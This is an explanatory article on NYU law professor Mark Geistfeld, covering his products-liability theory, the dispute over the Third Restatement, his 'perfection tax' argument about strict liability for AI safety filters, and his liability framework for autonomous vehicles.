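# Mark A. Geistfeld: From Products Liability to AI Liability

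## Geistfeld's career and the law he works on

Mark A. Geistfeld is an American legal scholar and economist at New York University School of Law. He works on tort law, the rules under which an injured person can sue for compensation over a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. He specializes in products liability, the rules that make sellers and manufacturers legally responsible for injuries from defective products. Since October 2024 he has led a project on civil liability for artificial intelligence at the American Law Institute (ALI), a private organization whose statements of the law American judges often follow.

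His views on AI matter in practice because the United States has no general federal statute on who pays when an AI system injures someone, which leaves the question mostly to state judges. They reason from earlier cases, and when those don't settle the question, they turn to treatises and to the ALI. Geistfeld has written a treatise on products liability and is now drafting the ALI's text on AI, though neither kind of text binds a court. He comes to the drafting having defended a particular theory of product defects for about twenty years.

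### Education, appointments and books

Geistfeld studied economics before law. Justia's *Mark Allen Geistfeld*, a résumé in an online directory of lawyers, lists a bachelor's degree in economics from Lewis & Clark College (1980) and a master's in economics from the University of Pennsylvania (1981). He earned a law degree from Columbia in 1989, after a year as editor-in-chief of the Columbia Law Review, and a PhD there in 1990, with fields in law and economics, industrial organization and public finance. He then spent a year as a litigation associate at the New York firm Dewey Ballantine, clerked for a year for Judge Wilfred Feinberg of the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, and spent another year in litigation at Simpson Thacher.

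Accounts differ on when Geistfeld joined NYU. The American Law Institute's *Mark Geistfeld* and the biography from his publisher, Aspen Publishing, give 1991 as the year he joined the full-time faculty. Justia gives 1992, as an assistant professor. The later date is more likely right, because he finished his law degree in 1989 and then held three one-year jobs. The two biographies that give 1991 also share so much wording that they are probably not independent sources.

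He became an associate professor in 1995 and a full professor in 1997, and held the Crystal Eastman chair from 2004 to 2009. He then became the first Sheila Lubetsky Birnbaum Professor of Civil Litigation, the post he still holds. Birnbaum became known for defending manufacturers against products liability claims, and Geistfeld gave the chair's first lecture, in January 2010, on a problem that defense lawyers like her face. According to NYU Law's *Geistfeld delivers inaugural Sheila Lubetsky Birnbaum Professor of Civil Litigation lecture*, he argued that jurors' sense of justice often clashes with the legal standard they must apply, because most people recoil from a company that weighs safety against cost. This observation may owe something to his work as an expert witness and consultant in tort and insurance cases.

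Geistfeld's economic approach shows in his chapter *Products Liability* (2009), which starts from the fact that courts ordinarily refuse to enforce contracts in which a seller disclaims liability. An economist has to explain what market failure prevents buyers and sellers from being left to bargain over safety themselves. The usual explanation is that buyers lack information. Buyers who do not understand a risk will not pay extra to avoid it, so a manufacturer that adds the safety feature loses sales to one that does not. But Geistfeld has never treated efficiency as the whole of tort law. The Law School Magazine's *The System Everyone Loves to Hate*, a survey of NYU's torts faculty from about 2011, identifies him as a self-described liberal egalitarian who combines economics with ideas of justice.

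Much of his scholarship also deals with insurance, because a liability rule determines whose insurance pays. Someone hurt by a product may already have first-party insurance, such as health insurance, that covers the loss. If the law makes the manufacturer pay instead, the manufacturer buys liability insurance and adds the premium to the product's price. Every customer then pays for a form of accident insurance, including those who already have their own. Anyone arguing for wider liability therefore has to show that this additional insurance is worth its cost.

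He also filed a brief as an outside adviser in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*, a Supreme Court case about vaccine injuries. He argued that a federal vaccine law left injured people free to sue under state tort law, but the Court ruled 6–2 that the law mostly bars such suits.

Geistfeld's treatise *Principles of Products Liability* (2006) explains the field through a few basic principles. Foundation Press published the third edition in April 2020, although the American Law Institute's biography dates it 2021. *Tort Law: The Essentials* (2008) explains tort law as a whole in terms of an injured person's right to compensation. His casebook, a teaching text of edited judgments with notes and problems, first came out as *Products Liability Law* (2012). The second edition was titled *Product Liability Law* (2021), and the third, published in 2025, has AI in its title. He has also worked with Robert Rabin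 of Stanford on another casebook, *Tort Law and Alternatives*, and co-edited a volume on AI and software liability in 2022.

### Fault, defects and the Restatements

If the handle of an electric kettle comes off and boiling water scalds its owner, she can sue the manufacturer for negligence. She has to show that it owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused the scald, and that she suffered damage. This is difficult because negligence depends on the manufacturer's conduct, which took place in a factory she has never seen, and even a careful manufacturer occasionally makes a bad handle.

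Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a person injured by a product must still prove that it was defective. Someone who scalds his own foot with water from a kettle that has no defect therefore has no claim. He would have one under strict enterprise liability, which makes a business pay for all the injuries its activity causes, without proof of fault or defect. American products liability does not go that far, and much of the argument over AI is about whether the law should.

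The modern rule comes from the ALI, which was founded in 1923 to clarify, modernize and improve the law. It is best known for its Restatements, which set out what courts have decided in a field as numbered rules with comments and examples. A Restatement has no legal force until a court adopts it. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from the mid-1960s, was adopted very widely. It makes a commercial seller of a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition liable for the physical harm that results, even if the seller took all possible care and the victim never bought anything from the seller. In a May 2026 podcast, Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, Geistfeld called section 402A the most successful provision of the Second Restatement. He said it took up about 14 pages, while the ALI's 1990s restatement of products liability alone took up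 more than 300 because of the three decades of cases that had followed.

That later volume, the Third Restatement of 1998, sorts defects into three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design: this one kettle left the factory with a cracked handle.
- A design defect is present in every unit, as when the lid of the whole model swings open if the kettle tips.
- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk they would not otherwise see, such as a steam vent hidden under the place where the hand goes.

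Manufacturing defects raise few theoretical problems because courts can compare the product with the manufacturer's own blueprint. A cracked handle doesn't match the blueprint, so it is defective however careful the factory was. Courts have no such blueprint for judging the design itself, so they need a different test, and they have used two.

Under the consumer expectations test, which grew out of section 402A, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works well for the handle, since nobody expects a handle to come off. But ordinary consumers have no expectation about whether the kettle's automatic cut-off should respond within three seconds of the kettle boiling dry or within ten. In his 2010 lecture Geistfeld took this point from an article by Birnbaum herself: when a danger is hidden and the design is complicated, buyers do not know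 how safe the product could have been. The test can also excuse a manufacturer too easily. A kettle sold with no lid is obviously dangerous, so it is no more dangerous than consumers expect and passes the test, even if a lid would cost pennies.

The risk-utility test, which the Third Restatement applies to designs, asks whether a feasible alternative would have reduced the risk at a justified cost. In its simplest form the comparison is arithmetic. Let *B* be the full cost of a safety feature per unit, including any loss of convenience, *p* the amount by which it lowers the chance of injury, and *L* the average loss when an injury happens. The design is defective without the feature if

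*B* < *p* × *L*

Suppose a locking lid would cut the chance of a serious scald over a kettle's life from 3 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000, and that such a scald costs the victim $80,000 on average. The lock then saves 2/100,000 × $80,000, or $1.60 a kettle. A kettle without the lock is defective if the lock costs a dollar, but not if it costs two dollars, in which case the person who is scalded bears the loss.

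Geistfeld stressed in his lecture that jurors dislike that last result. Lawyers have a different complaint, that the test looks a good deal like negligence, since a manufacturer that left out a one-dollar lock worth $1.60 has usually been careless as well, so it is fair to ask what remains of strict liability. States have divided between the tests, and for years scholars treated them as rivals, but Geistfeld argues in his treatise that they work together.

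The ALI also publishes Principles, and its AI project belongs to that series. A Restatement needs a body of decisions to restate, and there are few on AI. When the ALI appointed him, Geistfeld said in NYU Law's *Mark Geistfeld named as Reporter for ALI’s new Principles of the Law* that early suits over chatbots, mostly about copyright and privacy, did not yet add up to a body of case law worth restating. Both Restatements and Principles have short rules, which lawyers call black letter, followed by comments and by notes from the reporter, the scholar in charge of drafting. A Restatement's notes cite cases that support the rule, but Geistfeld told the podcast that the notes in the AI Principles show the drafters "just reasoning our way to these conclusions."

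His host suggested that a Principles project therefore leans toward what the law ought to be. Geistfeld resisted this, describing the task as working out what existing law requires once adapted to a new technology. His reason was partly strategic, since the ALI's members would fight over rules invented from scratch and courts would have no reason to defer to such rules. The distinction between adapting law and inventing it is less clear than he suggests, because adapting a rule to facts its makers never imagined involves choices that the old cases do not settle. Still, his approach commits him to defending each choice by reference to established doctrine.

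### From autonomous vehicles to AI

Geistfeld became interested in AI through self-driving cars. Around 2015, he recalled in the podcast, everyone was predicting that they would take over the highways within a couple of years, so he set out to learn how tort law would treat a crash. He found that existing doctrine could handle one, but he had to draw on nearly everything he knew to work out how. In the podcast and in the preface to his latest casebook, he compares the experience to taking a final exam in products liability. The work led to a 2017 article in the California Law Review, which in turn led him to Brussels.

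In spring 2020 the European Commission's Directorate-General for Justice and Consumers ordered a study of how existing tort law would deal with harm from AI. According to Geistfeld, Karner and Koch (2023), in *Comparative Law Study on Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the study was to leave aside the national laws implementing the EU's Product Liability Directive, cover only selected countries, and work through three agreed use cases. Ernst Karner and Bernhard Koch wrote the European part and Geistfeld the American one, and they finished in November 2020. The text later appeared in a volume the three edited with Christiane Wendehorst.

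The European part covers the use cases, which were autonomous vehicles, autonomous lawnmowers and combine harvesters, and autonomous drones. According to the contents list in Geistfeld and colleagues, Geistfeld's report has one half on AI in general and one on autonomous vehicles, with long annexes of state legislation. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) summarizes his findings. American law on AI was a patchwork, and legislators had focused mostly on vehicles. By June 2020, thirty-five states and the District of Columbia had statutes on autonomous vehicles, but only three states directly addressed liability after a crash, and only Tennessee dealt with liability and insurance comprehensively. Seven states had statutes expressly regulating the use of AI. Two of those let optometrists use it in eye assessments, provided they carried adequate liability insurance.

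Everywhere else, ordinary state tort law would govern, and Geistfeld set out four claims that a physically injured person might bring:

| Defendant | Basis of the claim |
|---|---|
| Operator | Negligence in deploying the AI |
| Manufacturer or other supplier | Strict products liability for a defect, if the AI determines how a product physically performs; negligence, if the AI only provides a service |
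| Owner | Negligence in entrusting the AI to a careless user or, under limited conditions, liability for that user's negligence |
| Operator and possibly owner | Strict liability, if the technology is abnormally dangerous even when used with reasonable care |

The claim against the manufacturer matters most for his later work. A robotic mower is a product, so a victim whose foot it runs over must prove a defect. A program that misreads an eye scan looks more like a service, in which case the patient must prove that someone was careless. Geistfeld expected carelessness to be hard to prove in many AI cases, partly because no customs of reasonable use had formed yet. Karner and Koch similarly worried that some victims in Europe would go uncompensated or undercompensated because they could not show what had happened inside an opaque system. The study described the law and made no recommendations,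 and its European half started from Germanic legal systems because its authors knew those best.

In the podcast, Geistfeld said he did this work while the Commission was developing the EU AI Act, and that officials wanted to know the state of American AI regulation. The timing fits, and his report did survey regulation, but the study concerned compensation after an injury, whereas the AI Act regulates the systems themselves. The Commission used the study for a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, which would have eased the victim's burden of proof. The Commission formally withdrew that proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

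Geistfeld's teaching moved in the same direction. The second edition of his casebook, published in 2021, ended its doctrinal chapters with a total of 29 problems on autonomous vehicles, each followed by his analysis. The third, *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI* (2025), has 51 problems on AI technologies. In each, students read an explanation of the technology and then apply the doctrine from the preceding chapter. The new edition also adds three main cases on social media platforms and the Amazon marketplace, areas where courts have had to decide whether something on a screen counts as a product. The Third Restatement had left that question open for software because of a lack of cases.

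In the casebook, Geistfeld assumes that AI belongs within products liability and does not need a subject of its own. The book's classroom problems cannot show that courts will decide as he would. On the older dispute over design defects, he argues that most courts have already built the risk-utility test into the consumer expectations framework, and he calls the result "strict products liability 2.0."

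## The treatise and his theory of product defects

Geistfeld's treatise, *Principles of Products Liability*, has a chapter titled "Strict products liability 2.0," and he gave the same name to a 2021 article that defends the idea at length. He argues that the consumer expectations test and the risk-utility test both determine what a consumer may reasonably expect of a product. Sometimes consumers already know what to expect, and when they don't, comparing risk and cost shows what they would expect if they were better informed.

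Geistfeld presents the combined rule as a fuller version of the implied warranty. The law adds this warranty to a sale whether or not the seller promises it, and it requires goods to be fit for their ordinary uses.

### From malfunctions to designs

In 1960 the New Jersey Supreme Court decided a case about an almost new car that suddenly turned ninety degrees and hit a wall. Green (2009), in *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements*, points out that the judges never asked whether the steering was badly assembled or badly designed. It was enough that the car had proved unsuitable for ordinary use. Geistfeld calls this kind of failure a malfunction, meaning that the product does not perform an ordinary function even at the minimal level consumers expect. A malfunction can come from the design, as in Green's example of a lounge chair with a sharp metal piece under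 the armrest that cut off part of a user's finger.

Liability for malfunctions is strict because buyers cannot protect themselves. In a 2022 review of the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the tort theorist Gregory Keating explains that a buyer cannot tell which car is defective or whether the factory checked its work, and so cannot enforce good quality control by shopping carefully or bargaining over terms. Strict liability enforces it instead by making the manufacturer pay for every malfunction.

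Once courts had adopted strict liability, injured people began to sue over products that had worked as designed. Green describes a 1978 California case in which a high-lift loader tipped over on sloping ground. The injured man argued that it should have had outriggers to steady it and a roll bar to protect the operator. In another, from 1994, a collision crushed the floor of a car against the driver's feet. Drivers expect a car not to explode at a traffic light, and the California court said that consumer expectations could decide such a case. But drivers have no settled view of how far the floor should bend in a collision at a closing speed of somewhere between thirty and seventy miles an hour.

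Geistfeld treats this ignorance as the reason for a second form of the consumer expectations test, though critics took it as proof that the test was useless for designs. His treatise separates actual expectations, which govern malfunctions, from reasonable expectations, which govern designs. A reasonable expectation is what a well-informed consumer would demand, which is any safety feature worth more to her than it adds to the price. The risk-utility test identifies these features, which include the one-dollar kettle lock but not the two-dollar one.

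This approach also covers obvious dangers, which the older consumer expectations test tended to excuse. A motorcycle is obviously more dangerous than a car, but some well-informed people still choose one because they value what it offers, so the danger is not a defect. A car without airbags may be just as obviously dangerous, yet Geistfeld regards it as defective because informed buyers would accept the risk only if they had no safer car to choose.

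Keating credits Geistfeld with an original answer to the objection that the risk-utility test alone now determines whether a product is defective. Geistfeld's answer is that the weighing takes place from the consumer's point of view and leaves out much that courts usually include. In *Denny v. Ford Motor Co* (1995), Judge Titone of New York's highest court listed seven factors for design cases in that state. They include the product's usefulness to the public as a whole and the manufacturer's ability to spread the cost of a safer design. A buyer deciding which features to pay for has no reason to consider either.

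Geistfeld favors the buyer's viewpoint for economic reasons. Prices include the cost of liability, so consumers both pay for legal protection and receive it. He concluded in his 2009 chapter that their preferences should therefore determine how much protection the law provides. This reasoning does not cover bystanders, who have not paid for the protection, and he treats their injuries separately.

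### The quarrel with the Third Restatement

The reporters who drafted the Third Restatement, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, interpreted the design cases differently. They dropped consumer expectations as an independent test of design and kept only the risk-utility test. In their view, the phrase "strict liability" only obscured that courts were applying negligence to designs.

Geistfeld replies that they restated professors' opinions instead of court decisions. Keating finds this convincing. He cites a 1991 study for the ALI that called it arbitrary to measure defects by "the uninformed safety expectations of uninformed consumers." Twerski expected the consumer expectations test to disappear, but most states kept some role for it.

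According to Geistfeld, a clear majority of courts have rejected the negligence-based view. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, for example, declined to adopt the Third Restatement in 2014, though it acknowledged that some of the Restatement's principles had informed its decision. In Connecticut's *Izzarelli v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* (2016), Justice Zarella wanted to replace the state's two design tests with the Third Restatement's standard, but only one colleague joined his opinion.

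Others read the record differently. Twerski and Henderson reviewed the first decade of decisions in 2009 and subtitled their article "The Triumph of Risk Utility." Even Clune (2024), who defends the consumer expectations test, accepts that many states have rejected it. Much of this disagreement is about classification. If a court calls liability strict but has the jury weigh the cost of a safer design against the risk, Twerski can count the decision as negligence under another name, and Geistfeld can count it as strict products liability 2.0. The majority he counts is good evidence that courts refuse to call their rule negligence, but weaker evidence that they accept his explanation, since he himself complains that hardly anyone has worked out the implied warranty as a tort doctrine.

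The dispute may change little in most design cases. In *The Value of Consumer Choice in Products Liability*, Geistfeld (2009) wrote that respect for consumer choice justifies the Third Restatement's own liability rules. His main objection then was that the drafters said too little about consumer expectations. He later considered the negligence-based rules often too vague on duty, breach and causation, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Strict Products Liability 2.0* (2021), a summary of a talk he gave that October.

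### Keating's objections

In *Is The Third Restatement of Design Defect A Defective Product?*, Keating argues that the ALI has no more authority than the law it restates. He therefore agrees with much of Geistfeld's criticism, which gives his doubts about the alternative more weight.

One doubt about the test is that well-informed consumers differ in how much safety they want. If some would pay for the kettle lock and others would not, asking what "the" informed consumer wants does not settle their disagreement. The motorcycle example suggests a partial answer. Where informed people reasonably differ, the law can let each of them choose, and call a design defective only when hardly any informed buyer would accept it. Geistfeld's 2009 article on consumer choice gives this answer some support, because it uses choice to explain why strict liability does not cover risks that a consumer has knowingly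 assumed. But the cutoff is an inference from his framework, not a rule he has laid down, and a court would still have to decide how many willing buyers are enough.

Keating bases his next objection on *Denny*. Nancy Denny braked hard to avoid a deer, and her Ford Bronco II, a small utility vehicle, rolled over. Ford argued that off-road driving required the features that made the vehicle unstable, such as its high center of gravity and narrow track. The jury found that the vehicle was not defective under the risk-utility test but that Ford had breached the implied warranty, and Denny won $1.2 million. Ford objected that the two findings were contradictory, but Titone held that they were compatible, because the vehicle's off-road value might outweigh the rollover risk even if the vehicle was unsafe for the daily driving for which Ford had sold it. Keating argues that if the two tests can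 produce opposite results, it is hard to see how one contains the other.

Geistfeld's framework allows a reply, though he does not make it himself. The conflict arose because the jury weighed off-road usefulness that Denny did not want. She had bought the vehicle for the apparent safety of four-wheel drive, and Ford's own marketing manual recommended presenting it as suitable for commuting and city driving. A well-informed buyer who wanted a car for the road would have given the off-road features no value and refused the extra rollover risk. Applied from her point of view, the risk-utility test gives the same result as the warranty claim. Titone's opinion gives this some support. He called the case distinctive because the purpose for which Ford sold the vehicle differed from the usefulness that the jury weighed.

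One difficulty with this reply is that other people bought the same model to drive over logs and rocks, and the design may have been right for them. A court would have to decide which group's expectations count, perhaps by looking at the advertising, and that brings back the problem of differing tastes. Titone also kept the two claims separate because New York's legislature had written the warranty into its commercial code, and a tort theory cannot override a statute. The dissent in *Denny v. Ford Motor Co* came closer to Geistfeld's position because it refused to use two separate analyses of defect.

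Keating's broadest worry is that Geistfeld, in correcting scholars who saw only negligence in products liability, sees only warranty. Keating believes that some strict liability for products rests on enterprise liability instead. Geistfeld argues against one version of that idea, which treats tort law as insurance, in a chapter of the treatise. He argues that the high cost of this insurance gives the law a reason to require a defect before anyone pays. The argument is strong when the victim is a customer, who would have to buy the insurance through the product's price, but much weaker when the victim is a pedestrian, who pays no part of that price.

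### Malfunctioning safeguards and the "perfection tax"

A court's definition of a malfunction makes little difference in most disputes over physical goods. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, an article dated July 2026, Geistfeld argues that AI changes this. He again criticizes the Third Restatement, which treats a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's own design. Nearly all malfunctions in physical goods come from manufacturing mistakes, and Geistfeld says the drafters therefore defined malfunctions the same way, as departures from what the manufacturer manifestly intended.

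An airbag shows why this seemed harmless. Its engineers specify physical triggers, such as a certain rate of deceleration. If a passenger is hurt in a crash that does not meet those triggers, and the airbag stays folded, it has still done what its maker intended. It has not malfunctioned, so the passenger has to show that the triggers were badly designed.

Developers usually write an AI system's safety objectives as outcomes to prevent, such as "filter harmful content." If a chatbot's filter lets through instructions that injure someone, the result is by definition contrary to what the developer intended. If a court treats the software as a product, every harmful output that gets past the filter is therefore a malfunction, and the developer is strictly liable for it even if the developer was careful and no one could have built a filter that caught it. Geistfeld calls the extra liability a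 perfection tax, because a developer can avoid it only by building a safeguard that never fails or leaving it out.

His remedy is to define malfunctions by consumer expectations, as he says the authors of section 402A originally did. The two definitions differ on the filter that occasionally fails:

| Event | Malfunction under the maker's intent? | Malfunction under consumer expectations? |
|---|---|---|
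| Airbag stays folded in a crash below its trigger | No, it met its specification | No, unless consumers expect it to deploy in such a crash |
| Airbag goes off in a parked car | Yes | Yes |
| Filter misses one harmful output, after an adequate warning that it will miss some | Yes, the developer meant to block it | No, informed consumers expect some misses |
| Filter stops blocking anything | Yes | Yes |

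To illustrate how large the tax might be, suppose an unfiltered chatbot would injure 100 users a year, at $10,000 each, and a filter would prevent 95 of those injuries. Under the intent definition, the developer of the filtered version owes $50,000 for the remaining five. The developer of the unfiltered version owes nothing for malfunctions, because that version has no safety objective to depart from.

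But the developer could still face claims for defective design. If the filter costs less than the $950,000 of injury it prevents, leaving it out fails the risk-utility test, and the 95 people it would have protected can sue. If they all win, the developer saves money by installing any filter that costs less than $900,000, and the tax discourages only filters that cost between $900,000 and $950,000. But if design claims are hard to prove and only one in twenty of those victims succeeds, the developer pays $47,500 in damages without the filter, which is less than it would pay with the filter even if the filter were free. The perfection tax is therefore a serious problem mainly where valid design claims often fail, or where a developer is considering a safeguard that the law does not already require.

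The argument also depends on how one describes the safeguard. An airbag also has the goal of protecting passengers, and if that goal defined the maker's intent, many crash injuries would count as malfunctions. Many content filters, in turn, have a trigger much like the airbag's, because they score each piece of text and block whatever scores above a threshold. A developer's lawyer would say that a filter that applied its threshold correctly had worked as intended. Geistfeld's point is strongest for systems that developers train toward a goal without specifying a trigger.

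A court might even avoid the problem without abandoning the Third Restatement. Geistfeld builds on Green's history of section 402A, but Green viewed the Third Restatement more favorably. Green thinks its section 3, which lets a jury infer a defect from the circumstances of an accident, roughly matches the original idea of an excessively dangerous product. The drafters first limited that section to manufacturing defects and then extended it to design defects. Green warned against overstating the match and said that courts would have to settle the matter through their use of section 3.

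Scholars dispute which defects section 402A was meant to cover. The legal historian George Priest argued in 1989 that its drafters meant strict liability to apply only to manufacturing defects. Green answered that the drafters cared about how a product performed and paid little attention to why it failed. If manufacturing defects had been their only concern, they would not have needed consumer expectations, because comparing the product with others of the same model would have been enough. Pushaw (2025), in *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability*, defends Priest, relying heavily on 54 examples in the official comments. He says that all but three concern manufacturing defects. Green reports that Priest himself counted 37 about manufacturing defects, eleven about unavoidably dangerous products, and six that were unclear.

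Pushaw concedes that nobody can definitively settle what the drafters intended, and he and Green agree that the drafters gave little thought to different types of defect. Green better explains why the drafters used consumer expectations at all. That explanation supports Geistfeld's definition of a malfunction, but it doesn't show that the drafters had any view about safeguards that are bound to fail occasionally.

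### What a warning can do

Under Geistfeld's remedy, an adequate warning about inherent dangers tells consumers that some risk remains, so a harm within that risk does not disappoint their expectations. Developers may respond by warning about everything. A notice that a chatbot "may produce harmful content" covers almost any failure but gives users little information about how often the filter fails or what it tends to miss. The law on what makes a warning adequate is also unsettled. According to a second review in Jotwell, Henderson and Twerski call it a "doctrine in distress" and would require the injured person to propose a reasonable alternative warning, which would protect a developer with a vague notice unless the victim could write a better one.

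Geistfeld's theory limits the effect of warnings. A car without airbags is defective even if the buyer can see they are missing, and by the same reasoning a filter can be defective even if the developer has disclosed its weakness. The treatise therefore treats redesign as a possible alternative to a warning. An injured user who had an adequate warning would lose the malfunction claim but could still argue that a better filter was feasible at a justified cost. She would then have to prove how an opaque system could have worked better, and strict liability for malfunctions was meant to spare her that burden.

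Many users will never have read the warning, but the test concerns the ordinary consumer, and an adequate warning can shape what ordinary consumers expect even if a particular user skipped it. The test is harder to apply to bystanders. If a chatbot's filter misses a request for dangerous instructions, the user might follow them and injure a neighbor who did not buy the product, agree to its risks or have any occasion to see the warning.

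American courts have long allowed bystanders to sue. In *Codling v. Paglia*, a New York court held Chrysler liable for a car whose steering was unfit for its purpose, even to people with no connection to the car. But Judge Titone later said in *Denny* that the *Codling* court had recognized a tort claim to avoid extending the warranty beyond the bargain between buyer and seller. This is awkward for Geistfeld's theory, which uses the warranty to explain the tort claim. Geistfeld answers that the warranty in tort is a separate doctrine, free of the contract rules about who bought from whom and what the seller disclaimed.

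That answer allows the neighbor to sue but doesn't settle whose expectations should decide her case. If the informed buyer's expectations govern, a warning given to one person reduces the rights of another who never received it. A court could instead ask what the public expects of a chatbot, but then the warning would protect the developer only if the information had become common knowledge. In his treatise's final chapter, on bystanders, Geistfeld describes an inherent limitation of strict products liability in their cases and turns to negligence to protect them. The neighbor would then have to prove that the developer was careless, which Geistfeld, in his report for the European Commission, expected to be difficult in many cases involving AI.

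## Liability for autonomous vehicles

A pedestrian hit by a driverless car is in much the same position as that neighbor. She did not buy the car or read its warnings, and there is no driver to sue. Geistfeld addressed such crashes in "A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles," his 2017 article in the California Law Review. Commentators then disagreed widely about who would pay. NYU Law's April 2017 account of the article, *Rules of the Road*, mentions a news report in which the answer was "No one knows." Geistfeld thought existing tort law already provided most of the answers. He also worried that legal uncertainty would delay a technology that could save thousands of lives.

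The article's proposals concern vehicles that need no human driver. Geistfeld sees no fundamentally new problem where a human must still supervise. *Where Tech Meets Tort* (Pankey, 2023), a law student's survey of his approach, gives the example of Joshua Brown, who was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when his car hit a truck and he died in 2016. Brown had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute trip, despite seven warnings, so a court could ask whether he drove with reasonable care. Geistfeld said in NYU Law's *In a Q&A, Mark Geistfeld examines the first criminal prosecution* (2022) that a carmaker must also design the car to keep drivers attentive, not just tell them to pay attention, because people with little to do become complacent.

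### One driver for a whole fleet

When a human driver crashes, tort liability depends on what that person did wrong in those few seconds. Some scholars wanted to judge driverless cars the same way, by asking whether a reasonable human driver would have avoided the crash. The notes to *How Novel Is Tort Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, a podcast by the law firm Tucker Ellis, list this among the approaches that Geistfeld considers misguided.

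Geistfeld reasons that a fleet of autonomous vehicles in effect has a single driver, because every car runs the same operating system and what one car learns on the road reaches the others. A crash by a fully functioning vehicle is therefore one result of the fleet's general way of driving, which he would judge by how often it causes crashes over millions of miles.

Judging an operating system by its performance across the whole fleet fits the law of design defects quite well, because every car in the fleet shares that design. A single crash doesn't show how many crashes the system prevents.

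In *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), Smith and Wansley agree that all of one company's robotaxis have the same driver "in a sense," but add that the vehicles do not all carry identical copies of the driving system. A company may run several vehicle models with different sensors and software versions, and a software change can introduce new errors. Last year's fleet data may therefore not fully match the current driving system. Geistfeld's approach needs a rule for how much of a safety record still counts after an update, since no company could repeat all its road testing for each new version.

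### Twice as safe, with the premium as a warning

Geistfeld concludes that a manufacturer can avoid liability for the crash of a fully functioning vehicle if it meets two conditions. The design condition is that premarket data show the fleet to be at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. A manufacturer with such data has met its duty to design a reasonably safe operating system, whatever happened in the particular crash. A design that falls short is not automatically defective, because Geistfeld treats the threshold as sufficient but not necessary proof of safety.

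Neither NYU Law's account nor the podcast notes give a reason for setting the level at twice as safe as human drivers. The risk-utility test does not supply one either, since a fleet could meet that level and still lack a cheap fix that would make it three times as safe. The problem grows as rival fleets improve, because an injured person can then point to a competitor's system as the feasible alternative. By 2022 Geistfeld was treating the level as a matter for regulators, and he told NYU Law he did not think it would be easy to get right.

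The other condition is an adequate warning. A car that is twice as safe will still crash sometimes, and under Geistfeld's theory of informed consumer expectations, the manufacturer has to make buyers aware of that risk. Few buyers could interpret a crash rate per million miles, so Geistfeld would have the manufacturer disclose the annual, risk-adjusted premium for insuring the vehicle. Insurers can calculate this premium because the fleet drives uniformly and predictably. A buyer could then compare the safety of two similar models that cost $700 and $1,100 a year to insure. The manufacturer would still have to explain the vehicle's limits, such as its inability to drive in heavy snow.

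Premium disclosure suits cars that people own. Smith and Wansley report that companies have so far deployed automated vehicles only in fleets, and that some robotaxi companies may be large enough to insure themselves, which would leave no market premium to disclose. Robotaxi riders neither buy nor insure the car, so they don't see a premium, and neither do pedestrians. A pedestrian's injuries may not affect the premium if nobody is liable for them, because liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable.

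### The proposed regulations and the remaining claims

State courts apply different tests for design defects, so a manufacturer selling nationally could meet its duties in one state and breach them in another. Geistfeld therefore proposed that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards, turn each condition into a regulation. One would govern premarket testing and the other disclosure of the inherent risk of a crash.

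Pankey counts three regulations because she lists the duty to update software after sale separately, though she also describes it as a supplement to the testing rule. In her example, a car hits a black cat on a black road, a situation that never came up in testing, and the manufacturer would have to correct the software in every car, not only that one. The testing rule would settle questions that juries are poorly placed to answer, such as how many miles a system must drive on freeways and in cities, and in what conditions.

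The regulations would leave most of tort law in place. In most states, a manufacturer that complied with them would also satisfy the corresponding tort duties. In the others they would override the conflicting state claims, an effect lawyers call implied preemption. The manufacturer would remain liable in these cases:

| Cause of the crash | Basis of liability |
|---|---|
| Physical hardware fails | Strict products liability |
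| A programming error makes the operating system malfunction | Strict products liability |
| A hacker interferes with the operating system | Strict liability, with possible limits |
| The design is not reasonably safe, or warnings about safe deployment are inadequate | Ordinary products liability |
| The design does not treat bystanders and consumers equally | Negligence |
| The manufacturer breaches the federal regulations | Negligence per se, meaning that the breach itself counts as carelessness |

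A manufacturer might program its cars to brake a little late because passengers may pay for a smooth ride, while pedestrians pay it nothing. The claim for bystanders addresses this incentive, since negligence law would require the manufacturer to give the safety of passengers and pedestrians equal weight.

Geistfeld was less certain about hacking. According to NYU Law, he expected courts to impose strict liability even if cyberterrorists took over an entire fleet, but he outlined ways for courts or policymakers to limit that liability. Ordinary crashes are predictable across a fleet because its vehicles are uniform, but that uniformity would also allow one attack to cause thousands of crashes at once, which would be much harder to insure.

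### A crash that a human would have avoided

An invented example shows why the choice of test matters. Conventional cars have 4 injury crashes per million miles, and a driverless fleet has 1.8. The fleet's rate is less than half the conventional rate, so it passes Geistfeld's test, and the manufacturer has disclosed the premium. On a clear afternoon, one of the fleet's cars hits a parked delivery van that sticks out into the lane, and a passenger breaks her arm. An attentive human would have steered around the van. Investigators find no broken sensor, programming error or sign of hacking.

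The manufacturer pays under a reasonable-driver test, because the car did worse than an attentive human would have done. It owes nothing under Geistfeld's test, because the operating system is safe enough across the fleet and the buyer was warned about the remaining risk. The passenger then has to rely on her own insurance.

The two tests lead to very different liability across a fleet. Over 100 million miles, conventional cars would have 400 injury crashes and the autonomous fleet has 180. If attentive humans would have avoided 60 of those 180, the manufacturer is liable for those 60 under the reasonable-driver test, with no credit for the 220 crashes that the fleet prevents. It is liable for none of the 180 under Geistfeld's test. The reasonable-driver test can also be too lenient. If a car hits a child whom no human could have seen in time, the manufacturer is not liable under that test,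 even if a better sensor would have detected her.

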